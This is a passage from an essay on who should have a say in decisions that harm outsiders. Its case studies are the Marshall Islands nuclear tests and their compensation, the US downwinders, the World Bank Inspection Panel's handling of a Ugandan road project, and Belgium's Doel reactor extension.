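The Marshall Islands are low coral atolls in the central Pacific with about 70 square miles of dry land. Germany acquired them in 1886, and Japan occupied them during the First World War and then ruled them without giving the islanders any part in government, as Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) recount in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Department. After the Second World War the islands became part of a United Nations trust territory that the United States administered. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958.

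Unlike the Mexicans in Arrhenius's example or the Danes opposite the Barsebäck plant, the islanders were governed by the state that tested the bombs. Both the all-subjected and all-affected principles therefore support their claim to a say.

Castle Bravo, the test of 1 March, used a new kind of fuel. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. Bikini was empty because the US Navy had moved its people away before the first tests in 1946, but 236 people were living on Rongelap and Utirik, about 100 and 300 miles to the east, according to *The BRAVO Test*. Those on Rongelap received up to 200 rems, two thousand times the yearly limit that the US Department of Energy later applied when it cleaned up the islands.

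Fallout from the Bravo test arrived within hours. Photographs in Kunkle and Ristvet's history show villagers on Utirik waiting for evacuation on 3 March, two days after the explosion. The task force also evacuated Rongelap and Rongerik. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed island residents, far more than lived on Rongelap and Utirik, and call Bravo the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians.

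The government foresaw that Bikini's people would be affected and removed them. The people of Rongelap and Utirik were at stake in fact and then actually affected, but the planners had left them where they were. This omission is harder to excuse than the commission's failure to invite the plateau's people. The task force was using an untried fuel, so a large error in the yield was itself a foreseeable risk. The Navy had also temporarily moved the people of Rongelap as a precaution in 1946, before two far smaller explosions. If ignorance excuses only planners who have done enough to find out who is at risk, the evidence answer does not clearly excuse the planners of Bravo.

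The same organisation also kept most of the records. Kunkle and Ristvet write that the task force documented its work thoroughly, both to leave a complete history and to protect the US government from unwarranted legal claims. Their own account draws mainly on those records. The islanders who later sought redress had to rely largely on evidence the other side had collected, some of which remained classified for decades.

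### What the islanders asked for

On 20 April 1954 a group of Marshallese leaders and citizens petitioned the United Nations, which supervised the trust territory, for an immediate end to the tests. If the tests had to continue, they asked the United States to move people and their possessions to a safe distance beforehand, teach them safety measures, and set money aside for those who had to leave their homes. They explained that land meant far more to the Marshallese than a place to plant crops or build houses. They asked for money only in case the tests they opposed went ahead.

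That July the UN's Trusteeship Council urged the United States to take precautions and to compensate the families it had moved, but did not call for an end to the tests. More than 50 of the 67 explosions took place after the islanders sent their petition. Their hearing may have led to more careful evacuations, but the United States kept the power to decide whether to test.

Public outcry elsewhere over Bravo probably had a larger effect. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat had also been caught in the fallout. Los Alamos credits the outcry with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. The treaty is an example of Goodin's first alternative, because it limits what governments may do and so protects people downwind whether or not they have a vote or know they are in danger. It came too late for the Marshall Islands,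 where the United States had stopped testing five years earlier.

### A full and final settlement

In the early 1980s, fourteen groups representing about 5,000 islanders sued the United States in its own courts, seeking more than $5 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2005 report *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*, the court allowed the people of Bikini to pursue a claim that the government had taken their property in violation of the Constitution. It also let some claims from Enewetak, the other atoll used for testing, go forward.

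The Compact of Free Association came into force in 1986, while the lawsuits were pending, and made the Marshall Islands a self-governing state in close association with the United States. Under Section 177, the United States provided $150 million as part of a "full and final settlement" of all claims arising from the tests. The court dismissed the cases, reasoning that it was too early to judge whether the new arrangement would compensate the islanders adequately.

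Marshallese voters had approved the Compact in a plebiscite in 1983, so the islanders had some voice in the settlement. But the plebiscite raised its own boundary problem. The whole country voted on a package that included independence, American aid and the nuclear claims, while the worst damage was on four atolls with a small part of the population. A national majority could give up claims that mattered most to a minority. Voters were also choosing between the package and an uncertain future as a territory of the state they were suing.

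The Section 177 agreement provided for a Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which the Marshallese parliament set up through the *Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal Act 1987*. Its judges heard claims for illness and damage to land and could award whatever they thought the harm was worth. However, they could not make the United States pay the awards, which had to come from the $150 million fund and the income it earned.

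The people of Bikini filed a claim for their land in September 1993, and the Nuclear Claims Tribunal awarded them $563,315,500, nearly four times the original $150 million fund. Of this, $33,814,500 was for hardship caused by the testing programme. In total the Tribunal awarded more than $91 million for personal injuries and $2.3 billion for property, as Briscoe (2025) reports, and by 2009 the fund was empty. Even the whole original fund would have covered only about 6 cents of every dollar awarded.

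The awards may have been too high. The Congressional Research Service considered the Tribunal's general method for valuing lost land reasonable, but thought the Tribunal had applied it in ways that inflated the result. In its view, the Tribunal had relied on rents that the Marshallese government had influenced, and had assumed that people lost more land for longer than they did and that landowners would have saved all their rent. Even if the property awards were halved, a generous allowance for this criticism, the total would still be about $1.24 billion, more than eight times the fund.

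The US government estimated that it had spent between $520 million and $550 million on all nuclear-related help up to the mid-2000s, far more than the $150 million. This included medical care, monitoring, cleanup and resettlement. About half was *ex gratia*, meaning that Congress paid without accepting a legal duty to. Marshallese officials reply that much of the money paid for American research on radiation and did not directly benefit the communities the tests had harmed. Nobody outside the two governments had the authority to decide which spending counted as compensation.

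### Harm discovered after the settlement

The negotiators of Section 177 knew that the evidence might change. Although the settlement was final, the agreement allows the Marshall Islands to ask for more money, but only if loss or damage arises or comes to light that nobody could reasonably have identified when the agreement took effect, and if this makes the settlement "manifestly inadequate". The clause is an unusually clear attempt to write the difference between *ex ante* and *ex post* knowledge into law.

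The Marshallese government used the clause in September 2000. The Congressional Record's *Petitions and Memorials* (2000) lists the government's Changed Circumstances Petition among those sent to a Senate committee that month. The government asked for $15.7 million in unpaid injury awards, $949 million in unpaid property awards to Bikini and Enewetak, $50 million for medical facilities, and $45 million a year for fifty years of health care. The total was about $3.3 billion, more than two-thirds of it for health care.

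The petition relied mainly on new information about how far the fallout had spread and how much radiation was considered safe. Records that the US Department of Energy declassified in the early 1990s suggested that the fallout had reached more of the islands than the government had previously disclosed. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended that people living on cleaned-up sites receive no more than 15 millirems of radiation a year above the natural background, while earlier cleanups in the Marshall Islands had used the Department of Energy's limit of 100.

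The declassified records are a stronger ground than the stricter standard. They are new facts under an old rule, like the illness on the plateau, whereas the stricter standard changes the rule after the event. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 15 millirem limit was a guideline, that officials applied it case by case, and that even nuclear weapons sites in the United States were generally cleaned to the 100 millirem limit. But the islanders asked for a level of protection that an American agency recommended for Americans, so they were not choosing a definition to suit themselves, and the American government can hardly call a rule arbitrary when its own experts wrote it.

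The argument from the facts depends on whose knowledge the clause refers to. If the US government held secret records of wider fallout in 1986, someone could have identified the damage when the settlement took effect, and on a strict reading the clause would not cover it. But that reading would reward the United States for its secrecy, because the islanders who signed could not have known. The clause makes sense as protection for the weaker party only if it refers to what that party could reasonably have discovered. Neither the petition nor the American reply, as the Congressional Research Service summarises them, settles this point.

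In November 2004 the State Department published a report, prepared with the Departments of Energy and Defense, concluding that the petition did not qualify as changed circumstances. It disputed the extent of the fallout, the estimated doses and the use of the stricter standard. A 1994 survey had found the worst contamination on northern islands that were then uninhabited, and safe radiation levels in inhabited areas. Committees in both houses of Congress held hearings in 2005, but Congress did not grant the request. The people of Bikini and Enewetak returned to the courts in 2006 and lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeals in 2010.

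The departments may have been right about the science, but the Department of Energy had inherited the testing programme and the Department of Defense had helped to run it. The petition asked the US government to find its own settlement inadequate, and the agreement gave no independent judge the power to overrule the government. The World Bank and some other international bodies have panels that hear complaints from people harmed by their projects, which at least separates the judge from the office that approved the project, but there was no such panel for the islanders' petition to Congress.

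In March 2024 the United States renewed its financial support under the Compact for another twenty years, with about $2.3 billion for the Marshall Islands. This includes $700 million for a trust fund, which the Marshallese government can use partly for communities affected by the tests. The $2.3 billion happens to match the Tribunal's property awards, but much of it pays for public services such as schools and hospitals. The United States still regards the nuclear claims as settled, so the new money is aid to a partner country rather than compensation, and families with unpaid Tribunal awards have no right to any of it.

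### Who was harmed, when nobody can tell

The earlier examples assumed that the victims are known once the harm has happened. The villagers downstream can point to their water, and investigators can trace the illness on the plateau to the plume. A case of cancer can rarely be traced to radiation so clearly. In 2004 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that testing would cause about 530 additional cancers among the 14,000 Marshall Islanders exposed to it. About 5,600 of them would have developed cancer without any fallout.

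On these figures, the tests would cause about one cancer in twelve, but doctors could not tell which ones. The Congressional Research Service reports that the compensation scheme therefore paid everyone who had certain types of cancer. The Institute also expected about half of the cancers to appear after 2004, almost fifty years after the last explosion.

Whether someone was actually affected is then partly a matter of probability, even after the event. A scheme that demanded individual proof would pay almost nobody and would leave out most of the 530. The scheme the Marshall Islands adopted pays many people whom the fallout did not make ill, to reach those it did. Erring this way seems fairer, since the tests created the uncertainty and the victims should not lose out because of it. But it makes the list of people paid an even poorer guide to who should have had a say, because everyone on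 the exposed atolls had something at stake, whether or not they later fell ill.

### The downwinders

The United States opened a second test site in Nevada in 1951 and exploded about 100 weapons there in the open air. Fallout drifted over ranches and small towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona, whose residents became known as downwinders. Like the islanders, they first sought compensation in court. In 1984 a federal judge held that the government had negligently failed to warn and protect them, and awarded damages to ten victims or their families. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law shields the government from lawsuits over discretionary policy decisions.

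After the courts would not act, Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. In it, Congress apologised on behalf of the nation and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties in the three states during the testing and later developed a listed cancer. Uranium miners could receive $100,000. As in the Marshall Islands, claimants did not have to prove that radiation had caused their illness. If a victim had died, close relatives could claim instead. Anyone who accepted the money gave up further claims against the government.

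In 2000 Congress extended compensation to more counties, more diseases, and workers who had milled or transported uranium ore. That year the money ran short, and the Justice Department sent successful claimants letters that were in effect IOUs. Within two years Congress provided the funds to honour them.

The Act still left out the people who lived closest to the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Nobody had warned or evacuated them. In March 2024 the Senate voted by 69 to 30 to extend the programme to New Mexico and other places, but the House of Representatives did not vote on the bill, and the programme lapsed that June. Congress revived it in July 2025 in a large budget law. The new version covers all of New Mexico, Utah and Idaho, raises the payment to downwinders to $100,000, and accepts claims until the end of 2027. It also covers some communities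 in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska that were exposed to nuclear waste.

### What the vote explains

The downwinders could vote in US elections and the islanders could not. It's tempting to explain the difference in their treatment that way.

| | Marshall Islanders | American downwinders |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits in US courts | dismissed after the 1986 settlement | damages awarded in 1984, overturned in 1987 |
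| Form of compensation | capped fund | fixed sum for each claimant |
| When the money ran out | most awards unpaid | Congress paid within two years |
| When the list of victims proved too short | petition rejected in 2004 | Congress widened the law in 2000 and 2025 |

The last two rows give this explanation some support. Representatives from Utah or New Mexico can reintroduce a bill every year, trade votes for support, and add the claim to a budget that their colleagues want to pass. The 2025 extension followed this pattern by combining New Mexico's claim with those of communities in other states. The Marshallese government can lobby Congress but has no votes there to trade.

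Even so, the right to vote did little for the downwinders at the time of the tests. The government held no referendum on the Nevada site and told people nearby that the tests were safe. In a national referendum, voters from a few rural counties would have had almost no effect on the result. Their votes became useful decades later, when compensation could be one item in a larger bargain. The downwinders had the strongest form of later voice, continuing representation in the legislature that owed them redress, but they still had to wait until 1990.

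Voting rights also fail to explain who was left out. New Mexico has elected members of Congress throughout the nuclear age, yet its downwinders waited 80 years after Trinity and 35 years after the first Act to be covered. Supporters of the wider bill also tried to include Colorado, Montana and Guam, an American island west of the Marshall Islands, but the 2025 law covers none of them. Guam's exclusion fits the explanation because it has no voting member of Congress, but Colorado and Montana have full representation. Some downwinders also could not vote at the time. Utah did not let Native Americans living on reservations vote in its elections until 1957, six years after the Nevada tests began.

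The two programmes differ in other ways that could account for part of the gap. The islanders also claimed for whole islands that had become unsafe to live on, which cost far more than a fixed payment for an illness. In 1986 their claims became part of an agreement between governments, which the United States could cite because it called the settlement final. Downwinders had signed nothing until each of them accepted a payment. Two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of the vote from these other causes, though the vote is the most plausible reason Congress kept returning to the downwinders' claims after first dealing with them.

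### Money in place of a say

Compensation can reach only people who are still alive. By the mid-2010s, about half of the Marshallese claimants with valid awards had died while waiting for their money, according to *Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal*, an encyclopedia article. From October 2006, the Tribunal initially paid only 5 per cent of each new award. The American programme paid the relatives of victims who had died. This may be just, since relatives have usually suffered too, but it can't repair the harm to the victims themselves.

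The amount also tends to depend on the payer. In the Marshall Islands the Tribunal assessed the damage independently, but the United States had already fixed the fund, so the assessment only showed the size of the shortfall. The American Act avoided the argument over value by paying everyone in a category the same amount. But Congress left the $50,000 payment unchanged for 34 years, and inflation more than halved its value. Even the $100,000 set in 2025 buys less than the original payment did in 1990.

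Goodin could fairly reply that neither programme is what he proposed. He had in mind a body of law with worldwide agreement behind it, whereas Section 177 was a bargain between a superpower and a territory it still administered, and the superpower decided whether to reopen it. A court that could order full payment would answer much of the objection about amounts. It would also answer some of the objection about delay, because claimants would not have to wait for Congress.

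It would not remove the objection that compensation gives people no power to refuse. The 1954 petition asked the United States to stop testing, but a liability rule would let the tests continue as long as the United States paid for the damage. Payment may be enough for a damaged boat, but it is less clear what sum would be equivalent to an atoll that a community had lived on for centuries. Market rents, which the Tribunal used, measure what the land would earn, not what its people would have accepted for it. If they would have refused any sum, the liability rule has taken an atoll that a property rule would have let them keep.

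A vote would not have given them this power either. If everyone with something at stake in American nuclear weapons had voted on the test, including the whole American public, the islanders would have lost by an enormous margin. Arrhenius suggests that influence can take different forms. People whose homes would become uninhabitable have a claim to a veto, like the woman in his marriage example. People exposed to a small extra risk may have a claim only to a vote or a hearing, and compensation is a closer substitute for these than for a veto. This grading is a reconstruction, and it is hard to apply because the organisers must know beforehand how badly each group will suffer. Based on the forecasts for Bravo, the people of Rongelap would have had no veto.

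However, even a hearing might have changed what happened to them. The people of Rongelap could have reminded the task force that the Navy had moved them in 1946 and asked why it was not moving them again. Compensation paid years later could not give them the chance to ask when it would have been useful.

Economists answer that a government that expects to pay for damage will take care to avoid it. On this view, the planners of Bravo would have moved the people of Rongelap because leaving them in place would have been expensive. This works only if planners expect the bill to be large and to reach someone they answer to. In 1954 there was no compensation law for the islanders. The settlement came 32 years later with a fixed limit, and the officials who had chosen the site did not have to pay it.

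## Complaints after the harm: a World Bank road project in Uganda

Nobody independent of the US government decided the Marshall Islanders' petition for more money. By contrast, people who say that a World Bank project has harmed them can go to the Inspection Panel, whose three members work separately from the managers who run the Bank's projects. The Panel offers *later voice*, a hearing after the decision for people who had no say in it. In December 2014 residents of a town in western Uganda complained to the Panel about a road project, which the Bank's president cancelled a year later. The Bank came to accept much of what the residents said, so a weak complaint cannot explain the disappointments of the case.

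### How the Panel works

The World Bank lends money to governments for roads, dams and similar projects. Its staff, whom the Bank calls Management, prepare and supervise the projects, and a board of executive directors representing the member governments approves them. People who live beside a dam have no vote at either stage. Protests by such people led to the creation of the Panel in 1993. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), an article by a campaigner at the German organisation Urgewald, credits this to the Narmada Bachao Andolan, a movement of Indian communities opposed to dams, and to related advocacy.

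The World Bank (2025) adopted the current rules in a board resolution that March. A complaint must come from at least two people in the borrowing country who share an interest, or from their representative. They must claim that the Bank seriously failed to follow its own operational policies, and that this has harmed them or threatens to. They must also have raised the problem with Management and found the answer inadequate. Complaints that concern only the borrowing government do not qualify. Because a threat of harm is enough, people can complain before the board approves a project. The Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve* praises this because Management can still change the design at that stage.

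Management has 21 business days to respond to a complaint. The Panel then has another 21 to check that the complaint meets the conditions and to recommend for or against an investigation. If the Panel recommends one, the board authorises it without judging the merits. Before the investigation starts, a separate Dispute Resolution Service offers mediation between the complainants and their government, which can last a year, or eighteen months if both sides agree. If they sign an agreement, the Panel closes the case without deciding whether the Bank broke its rules. Otherwise the Panel investigates and reports to the board. Management then has six weeks to propose an action plan and must consult the affected people about it. The board decides whether to approve the plan.

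The Panel cannot stop a project, award compensation or recommend a remedy. It can visit the country only with the government's consent, and it must not appear to be investigating the government. It needs the board's approval to check whether Management has carried out the action plan. After signing a confidentiality agreement, the complainants may read the investigation report at the Bank's local office on two consecutive working days, but they may not copy any of it.

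The changes that the board agreed in 2020 included mediation, these checks and a longer time limit for complaints. According to the World Bank's *Conclusion of the Inspection Panel Toolkit Review* (2020), the Panel previously could not register a complaint once a project had closed or the Bank had paid out 95 per cent of the money. For projects approved since the change, people can complain until 15 months after the loan closes. Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff* cites Kristen Genovese of the Dutch Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, who still had concerns about the time limit on mediation and the requirement to show a serious violation. Fifteen months is also short for slow harms such as the cancers in the Marshall Islands.

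In June 2026 the World Bank (2026) announced that the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the complaints office for the Bank Group's private-sector arms would merge, so the rules will soon change again. The three bodies will keep their present rules until the merged one is ready.

### Which harms count

Miller and Arrhenius disagree about baselines, with Miller comparing people's situation with the past and Arrhenius comparing the options. Under its rules, the Panel compares people's situation with what it would have been without the project. A family that loses its field to a road has suffered harm, but a family that hoped for a construction job and did not get one has not. This baseline is close to Miller's, except that if a district was already getting poorer, the Panel does not count the whole decline against the project. The Panel also ignores rejected alternatives, so a village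 that gains a little from the chosen route has no complaint, even if another route would have served it far better.

The requirement that the Bank broke a rule excludes more people than the baseline does. Suppose the Bank had paid for the imaginary north quarry after carrying out every survey its policies require. The 40 people downstream would have lost their clean water, but not because of any failure by the Bank, so the Panel would say so and stop examining the harm. They would have a case only if the Bank's staff neglected the pollution after it was discovered, because the policies cover supervision as well as design. The Marshall Islands settlement had the opposite rule, and could be reopened only for damage that nobody could reasonably have identified.

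The resolution's approach matches the evidence answer, which judges an omission by what the organisers knew or should have found out, although the resolution does not discuss democratic theory. People can complain to the Panel about harm caused by carelessness, but not about harm caused by bad luck alone.

### The road from Kamwenge to Fort Portal

The Ugandan project began in 2009 with a $190 million loan, and in 2011 the Bank added $75 million to upgrade 66 kilometres of road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal. Roads carry 90 per cent of Uganda's passengers and freight, and the planners expected better access to markets, schools and hospitals. The social problem they prepared for was the expected displacement of about 2,200 people.

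The World Bank's *Lessons Learned and Agenda for Action* (2016), an internal review, quotes the final environmental and social assessment on other social effects. One sentence predicted more HIV because a better road would bring more trade and movement. Another warned that workers' camps could become centres of prostitution or illicit sex unless the contractor forbade its men to mix with local people. Neither mentioned children. The assessment had proposed Category A, which receives the most scrutiny and supervision money, but the project went ahead in Category B. Neither the minutes nor the project's data sheet explains why.

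Work began in August 2013 and brought more than 400 workers into the area. The contractor, China Railways Seventh Group, had to write a plan for managing risks at the site. The plan warned of "potential increased sexual exploitation of young girls", pregnancies and girls leaving school. Bank staff asked for it at least three times, but according to the World Bank's *Management Response to Request for Inspection Panel Review* (2015) they received it only in July 2015.

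The harm had already happened when people from the town of Bigodi wrote to the Panel on 19 December 2014. They reported that road workers were having sex with underage girls and harassing female employees, and that families had not been properly paid for their land. KHL's *Ugandan road project halted over sexual misconduct claims* describes a later report by Joy for Children, a Ugandan organisation, that at least nine girls had left one secondary school between September and December 2014, all saying that construction staff had made them pregnant. Bank staff found credible evidence of at least three cases of sexual misconduct with minors, including one pregnancy. That is probably an undercount, because the staff also said people were reluctant to talk to them. At least five people also died in connection with the works, including a child who drowned in an excavation pit.

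### From complaint to cancellation

The Panel did not register the December complaint because the residents had not first told Management about the abuse. According to its record of the case, *Transport Sector Development Project Additional Financing*, the Panel wanted to give Management a chance to respond. Management responded slowly. Staff from the Bank's country office visited in January and February 2015 but could not substantiate the claims. In late April, local primary teachers told a Bank team that they knew of no child abuse in the area.

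Joy for Children could have helped earlier, but it was also lobbying the Bank over its safeguard policies, so some staff distrusted its motives. When the Bank and the group finally worked together in May, they confirmed that road workers had abused girls. The internal review concluded that the initial reluctance was a mistake and that residents had understandably lost confidence in the Bank.

In September 2015 three representatives complained again, attaching handwritten notes from 58 residents and asking the Panel to keep their names secret. This time the Panel registered the complaint. The project was due to close on 31 January 2016, so a complaint made five months later would have missed the old time limit. The Bank suspended the project on 22 October, ten months after the first letter. Uganda's roads authority gave the contractor a list of 36 breaches to correct by the end of November,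 but the contractor fully corrected only one. On 21 December the World Bank (2015) announced that its president, Jim Yong Kim, had cancelled the funding. He blamed the Bank, the Ugandan government and the contractor.

Kim did not wait for the Panel, whose team was in Uganda that day to check whether the complaint was eligible. In an August statement (World Bank 2016), he called this a highly unusual step, taken because the allegations were so serious. The Panel still investigated and documented many breaches of Bank policy that had contributed to the harm. Management agreed that its preparation and supervision had been seriously weak. In November 2016, 23 months after the first complaint, the board approved an action plan.

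In December 2015 the Bank had also offered to help the Ugandan ministry responsible for children develop an emergency child protection programme, starting in the communities along the road. The Accountability Research Center (2018) reports that affected people received support services. The Early Warning System's *Uganda* describes a later grant meant to improve services for child survivors of sexual violence in Kamwenge and Kabarole, the districts at either end of the road. The Bank also launched a global task force on gender-based violence and drafted guidance for its staff on projects that bring in large numbers of workers.

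### What the planners could have known

The planners foresaw that the road would displace people, but their list of those affected was wrong. A design review later moved parts of the route, sparing some households and affecting others, and the total rose to more than 2,800. Nobody in 2011 could have named every family on the final list, but engineers often move routes, and a cautious planner would have allowed for that.

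The planners did not prepare for the harm to girls. In its response to the complaint, Management said that the assessment had clearly identified the risks but had relied on vague safeguards. A year later, the internal review found that the assessment itself lacked detail. Either way, the harm was foreseeable. Sexual abuse of minors and early pregnancy were common and well documented in Uganda, and the danger of moving hundreds of men into a poor district was well known. Nobody could have known which girls the workers would harm, but ex post contractualists would say that this doesn't weaken the harmed girls' complaints.

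Planners cannot study every possible effect of a road, and the ones they miss look obvious in hindsight. This defence is weaker for the Bank because it could have looked harder. It prepared the 2011 extension on a budget of $50,000, about seven cents for every $100 it lent. During preparation it also agreed to hire local organisations to work with the communities, but it never did, apparently because the roads authority objected.

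A vote would not have protected the girls either. They were too young to vote, and even if every adult along the road had voted, they could have approved the project by a large majority without thinking of the girls. An ordinary public meeting might also have missed the problem, given what the teachers told the Bank. The girls needed someone whose job was to ask about them in particular, which is roughly what Joy for Children did after the harm had begun.

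### Authors, editors and outsiders

*Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), by the philosopher Philip Pettit, gives a reason to value complaints procedures as more than a poor substitute for voting. Pettit argues that people can control government as indirect authors, by electing the officials who make decisions, and as editors, by challenging particular decisions before an impartial body. Majorities can ignore minorities in elections, so democracy needs both kinds of control. In his view, a challenger need not win, but she must get a proper hearing and be able to see that the decision served interests she shares and was not simply someone else's will imposed on her.

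Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, address a further problem, that the people harmed may be outsiders. For them, holding someone accountable means having the right to apply standards to their conduct, judge it and impose a sanction. On one model, this right belongs to those who entrusted the power, and on another to those affected by its use. The World Bank is reasonably accountable on the first model because its directors represent governments. On the second, the residents of Bigodi had a claim on the Bank even though they had no part in running it. Grant and Keohane point out that people are always held to account after the event, but that expecting a sanction can make officials more careful beforehand.

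The Panel gives outsiders only part of what these accounts require. The residents could start an inquiry, but the Panel judged the Bank by the Bank's own standards, and only the board or the president could impose a sanction. The Panel falls short of the forum Pettit's editors need because it can only report on decisions, not overturn them.

Even so, a standing right to complain can add to the legitimacy of the original decision in a way that later compensation cannot, because the right is already in place when the board votes. Supporters of Pettit can therefore say that the people along the road had some control over the project from the start. This argument, a reconstruction from his theory, doesn't rely on retroactive legitimacy, but it does require that people know about the right and can use it in time.

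### Who finds the Panel

People affected by a project often don't know about the Panel. A task force that the Bank Group's boards appointed to study the merger reported in its *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) that complainants generally find it difficult to learn that the Panel and its sister bodies exist. Governments that borrow from the Bank don't have to tell the people living around a project about the Panel. Many of those people cannot read well or have no computer, and some don't know that the Bank is paying for the project.

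By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026), an opinion piece. That is fewer than six a year. The task force found that the Panel handles few cases for the size of the Bank's portfolio compared with similar bodies at other development banks, and that its conditions for accepting complaints are more complex and restrictive than theirs. The low number may therefore not simply mean that few projects do serious harm.

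The Panel has defended its conditions by describing itself as a last resort. It fears that it could be flooded with complaints if people no longer had to go to Management first. In the Ugandan case, this requirement meant that residents who feared retaliation had to approach the managers of the project they were complaining about. It also contributed to a nine-month delay between their first letter and the Panel's registration of their second complaint. The task force disagreed that the Panel should be a last resort, and noted that most comparable bodies no longer work that way.

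### What a complaint can change

Contesting a decision is weaker than taking part in it, mainly because contesting comes later. The residents first complained sixteen months after work began, when at least some of the girls were already pregnant. They could in theory have complained before the board approved the 2011 loan, but at first they seem to have had little information about the road or how it would affect them.

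A successful complaint does not guarantee a remedy either. The task force says that numerous investigations led Management to act. But the Bank Information Center's *World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system* reports a Bolivian case in which the Panel traced harm from a road project to Management's failure to follow its own policies, and the communities say they have still received no redress. The Accountability Research Center adds that managers generally respond defensively and treat an investigation as a contest to win.

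Uganda offers a fair test of Grant and Keohane's hope that accountability improves conduct in advance. In January 2016 the World Bank suspended payments for construction on two other projects run by the same roads authority, until the authority was better able to meet environmental and social standards (World Bank 2016). In November 2020 the Inspection Panel registered a complaint about one of them, a road scheme in the north-east. The Panel's *Uganda* (2023) summarises the investigation, which found that poor management of the contracts had left gaps in responsibility for safeguards and that local people had suffered as a result. The complaints may have differed from those in Bigodi, and one project is weak evidence about the Bank's work elsewhere, but the Bank had singled out this project for extra care after the earlier failure.

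### Who lost when the Bank withdrew

Cancellation was the strongest sanction available to the Bank, but it also harmed people along the route who had done nothing wrong and had expected a better road. The whole project covered about 225 kilometres, according to Biryabarema's Reuters report, *Sexual harassment prompts World Bank to cancel Ugandan project*, so some of them lived far from Bigodi. The loss was smaller than the headline figure of $265 million suggests, because the project had only weeks left to run and the Bank could cancel only what it had not yet paid out.

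Cancelling the project was a new decision that affected a different group of people from those who had complained. The residents had asked the Bank to deal with the abuse, settle their land claims and make the works safer. Three representatives and 58 people who wrote notes could not speak for everyone who used the road, and Kim did not put the choice to the wider public. The Panel would be of little use to people who objected to the cancellation, because it measures harm against the situation without the project, and cancelling roughly restores that situation. They would have a case only if the abandoned works had left them worse off than they were with the old gravel road, and if the Bank had caused this by not following its policies.

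By cancelling, Kim gave up the chance to release the money under a new contractor, which was the Bank's best means of getting the roads authority to behave differently. He could reply that the alternatives were worse, since the contractor had ignored almost every demand, the authority was still considering its options for ending the contract, and further payments would have kept the same workers near the same schools. But suspension had already stopped the payments. Management addressed part of the worry about lost influence by insisting that Uganda still had to finish compensating people for their land.

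In 2016 the Bank went further and temporarily withheld all new lending to Uganda. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uganda*, the Bank later released its frozen road funds after President Yoweri Museveni promised to respect its safeguards and continue a campaign against violence towards women and girls. It did not resume funding for the road between Kamwenge and Fort Portal.

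## Consultation after the decision: the Doel reactors in Belgium

The people of Bigodi could complain to the World Bank about the road, but they had no say before it lent the money. EU law gives people, including those in neighbouring member states, the right to comment on a project likely to harm their environment before the authorities approve it. In 2015 the Belgian parliament extended the life of two nuclear reactors at Doel, near the Dutch border, without giving anyone that chance. Belgium consulted its neighbours six years later, while the reactors were running. No serious accident happened in the meantime, so the neighbours complained mainly about being left out of the decision, not about harm.

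### The law of 2015

Doel lies on the river Scheldt near Antwerp. In 2003 the Belgian parliament decided to build no new nuclear power stations and to close the existing ones after 40 years of operation. Under that timetable Doel 1 stopped producing electricity in mid-February 2015, and Doel 2 was to follow later that year. On 28 June 2015 parliament extended the life of both reactors by about ten years, Doel 1 until 15 February 2025 and Doel 2 until 1 December 2025. That November the government and Electrabel, which owns and runs the plant, agreed on €700 million of works to modernise the reactors and meet current safety standards, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Belgian law extending the operating life of nuclear power stations* (2019).

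Parliament was worried about power cuts and passed the law without an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects that the public can comment on. In January 2016 two environmental associations, Inter-Environnement Wallonie and Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the law.

The Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 34/2020* (2020) records the government's reply that the law was a general choice of energy policy, which the EU treaties leave to each member state, and that it expressed the will of the Nation. This argument presupposes one answer to the boundary problem. A Belgian majority may be entitled to settle Belgian energy policy, but people on the Dutch side of the border, who would share the consequences of an accident, do not elect the Belgian parliament. Their position is much like that of the Danes opposite the Barsebäck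 plant.

In June 2017 the Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts. The Belgian court also asked whether it could keep the law's effects in place if the law breached EU rules (Cour constitutionnelle, *Prolongation Doel 1 & 2*, 2017). From then on, everyone involved knew that the associations might win without stopping the reactors.

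### A breach, and a reprieve

In July 2019, the EU court ruled that the extension and the €700 million of works were a single project, with environmental risks comparable in scale to those of starting the reactors for the first time. Belgium should therefore have carried out an environmental assessment before passing the law, even though Doel 1 still needed a separate permit to restart. Because Doel is so close to the Netherlands, Belgium should also have followed the EU procedure for consulting neighbouring states before passing the law.

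Under EU law, a project needs no separate consultation or assessment if parliament adopts it in detail by a specific law and the parliamentary debate achieves the aims of the rules, including informing the public. The Constitutional Court found that the Belgian debate did not meet this standard. According to its press summary, the Grondwettelijk Hof's *Persbericht over arrest 34/2020* (2020), members had voted on the extension but not on the works, and they lacked enough information. Yet they had a list of the necessary works and a draft of Electrabel's plan for running the reactors longer, so experts could have worked out the effects in time. The evidence answer, which excuses organisers who could not have known better, does not excuse Belgium.

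On 5 March 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the law. In Belgium an annulment normally applies retroactively, which would have left the reactors without a legal basis for the previous five years and forced them to stop. The court instead kept the law's effects in place until parliament passed a new one, with a final deadline of 31 December 2022. Before passing it, parliament had to ensure that there was an assessment, public participation and cross-border consultation.

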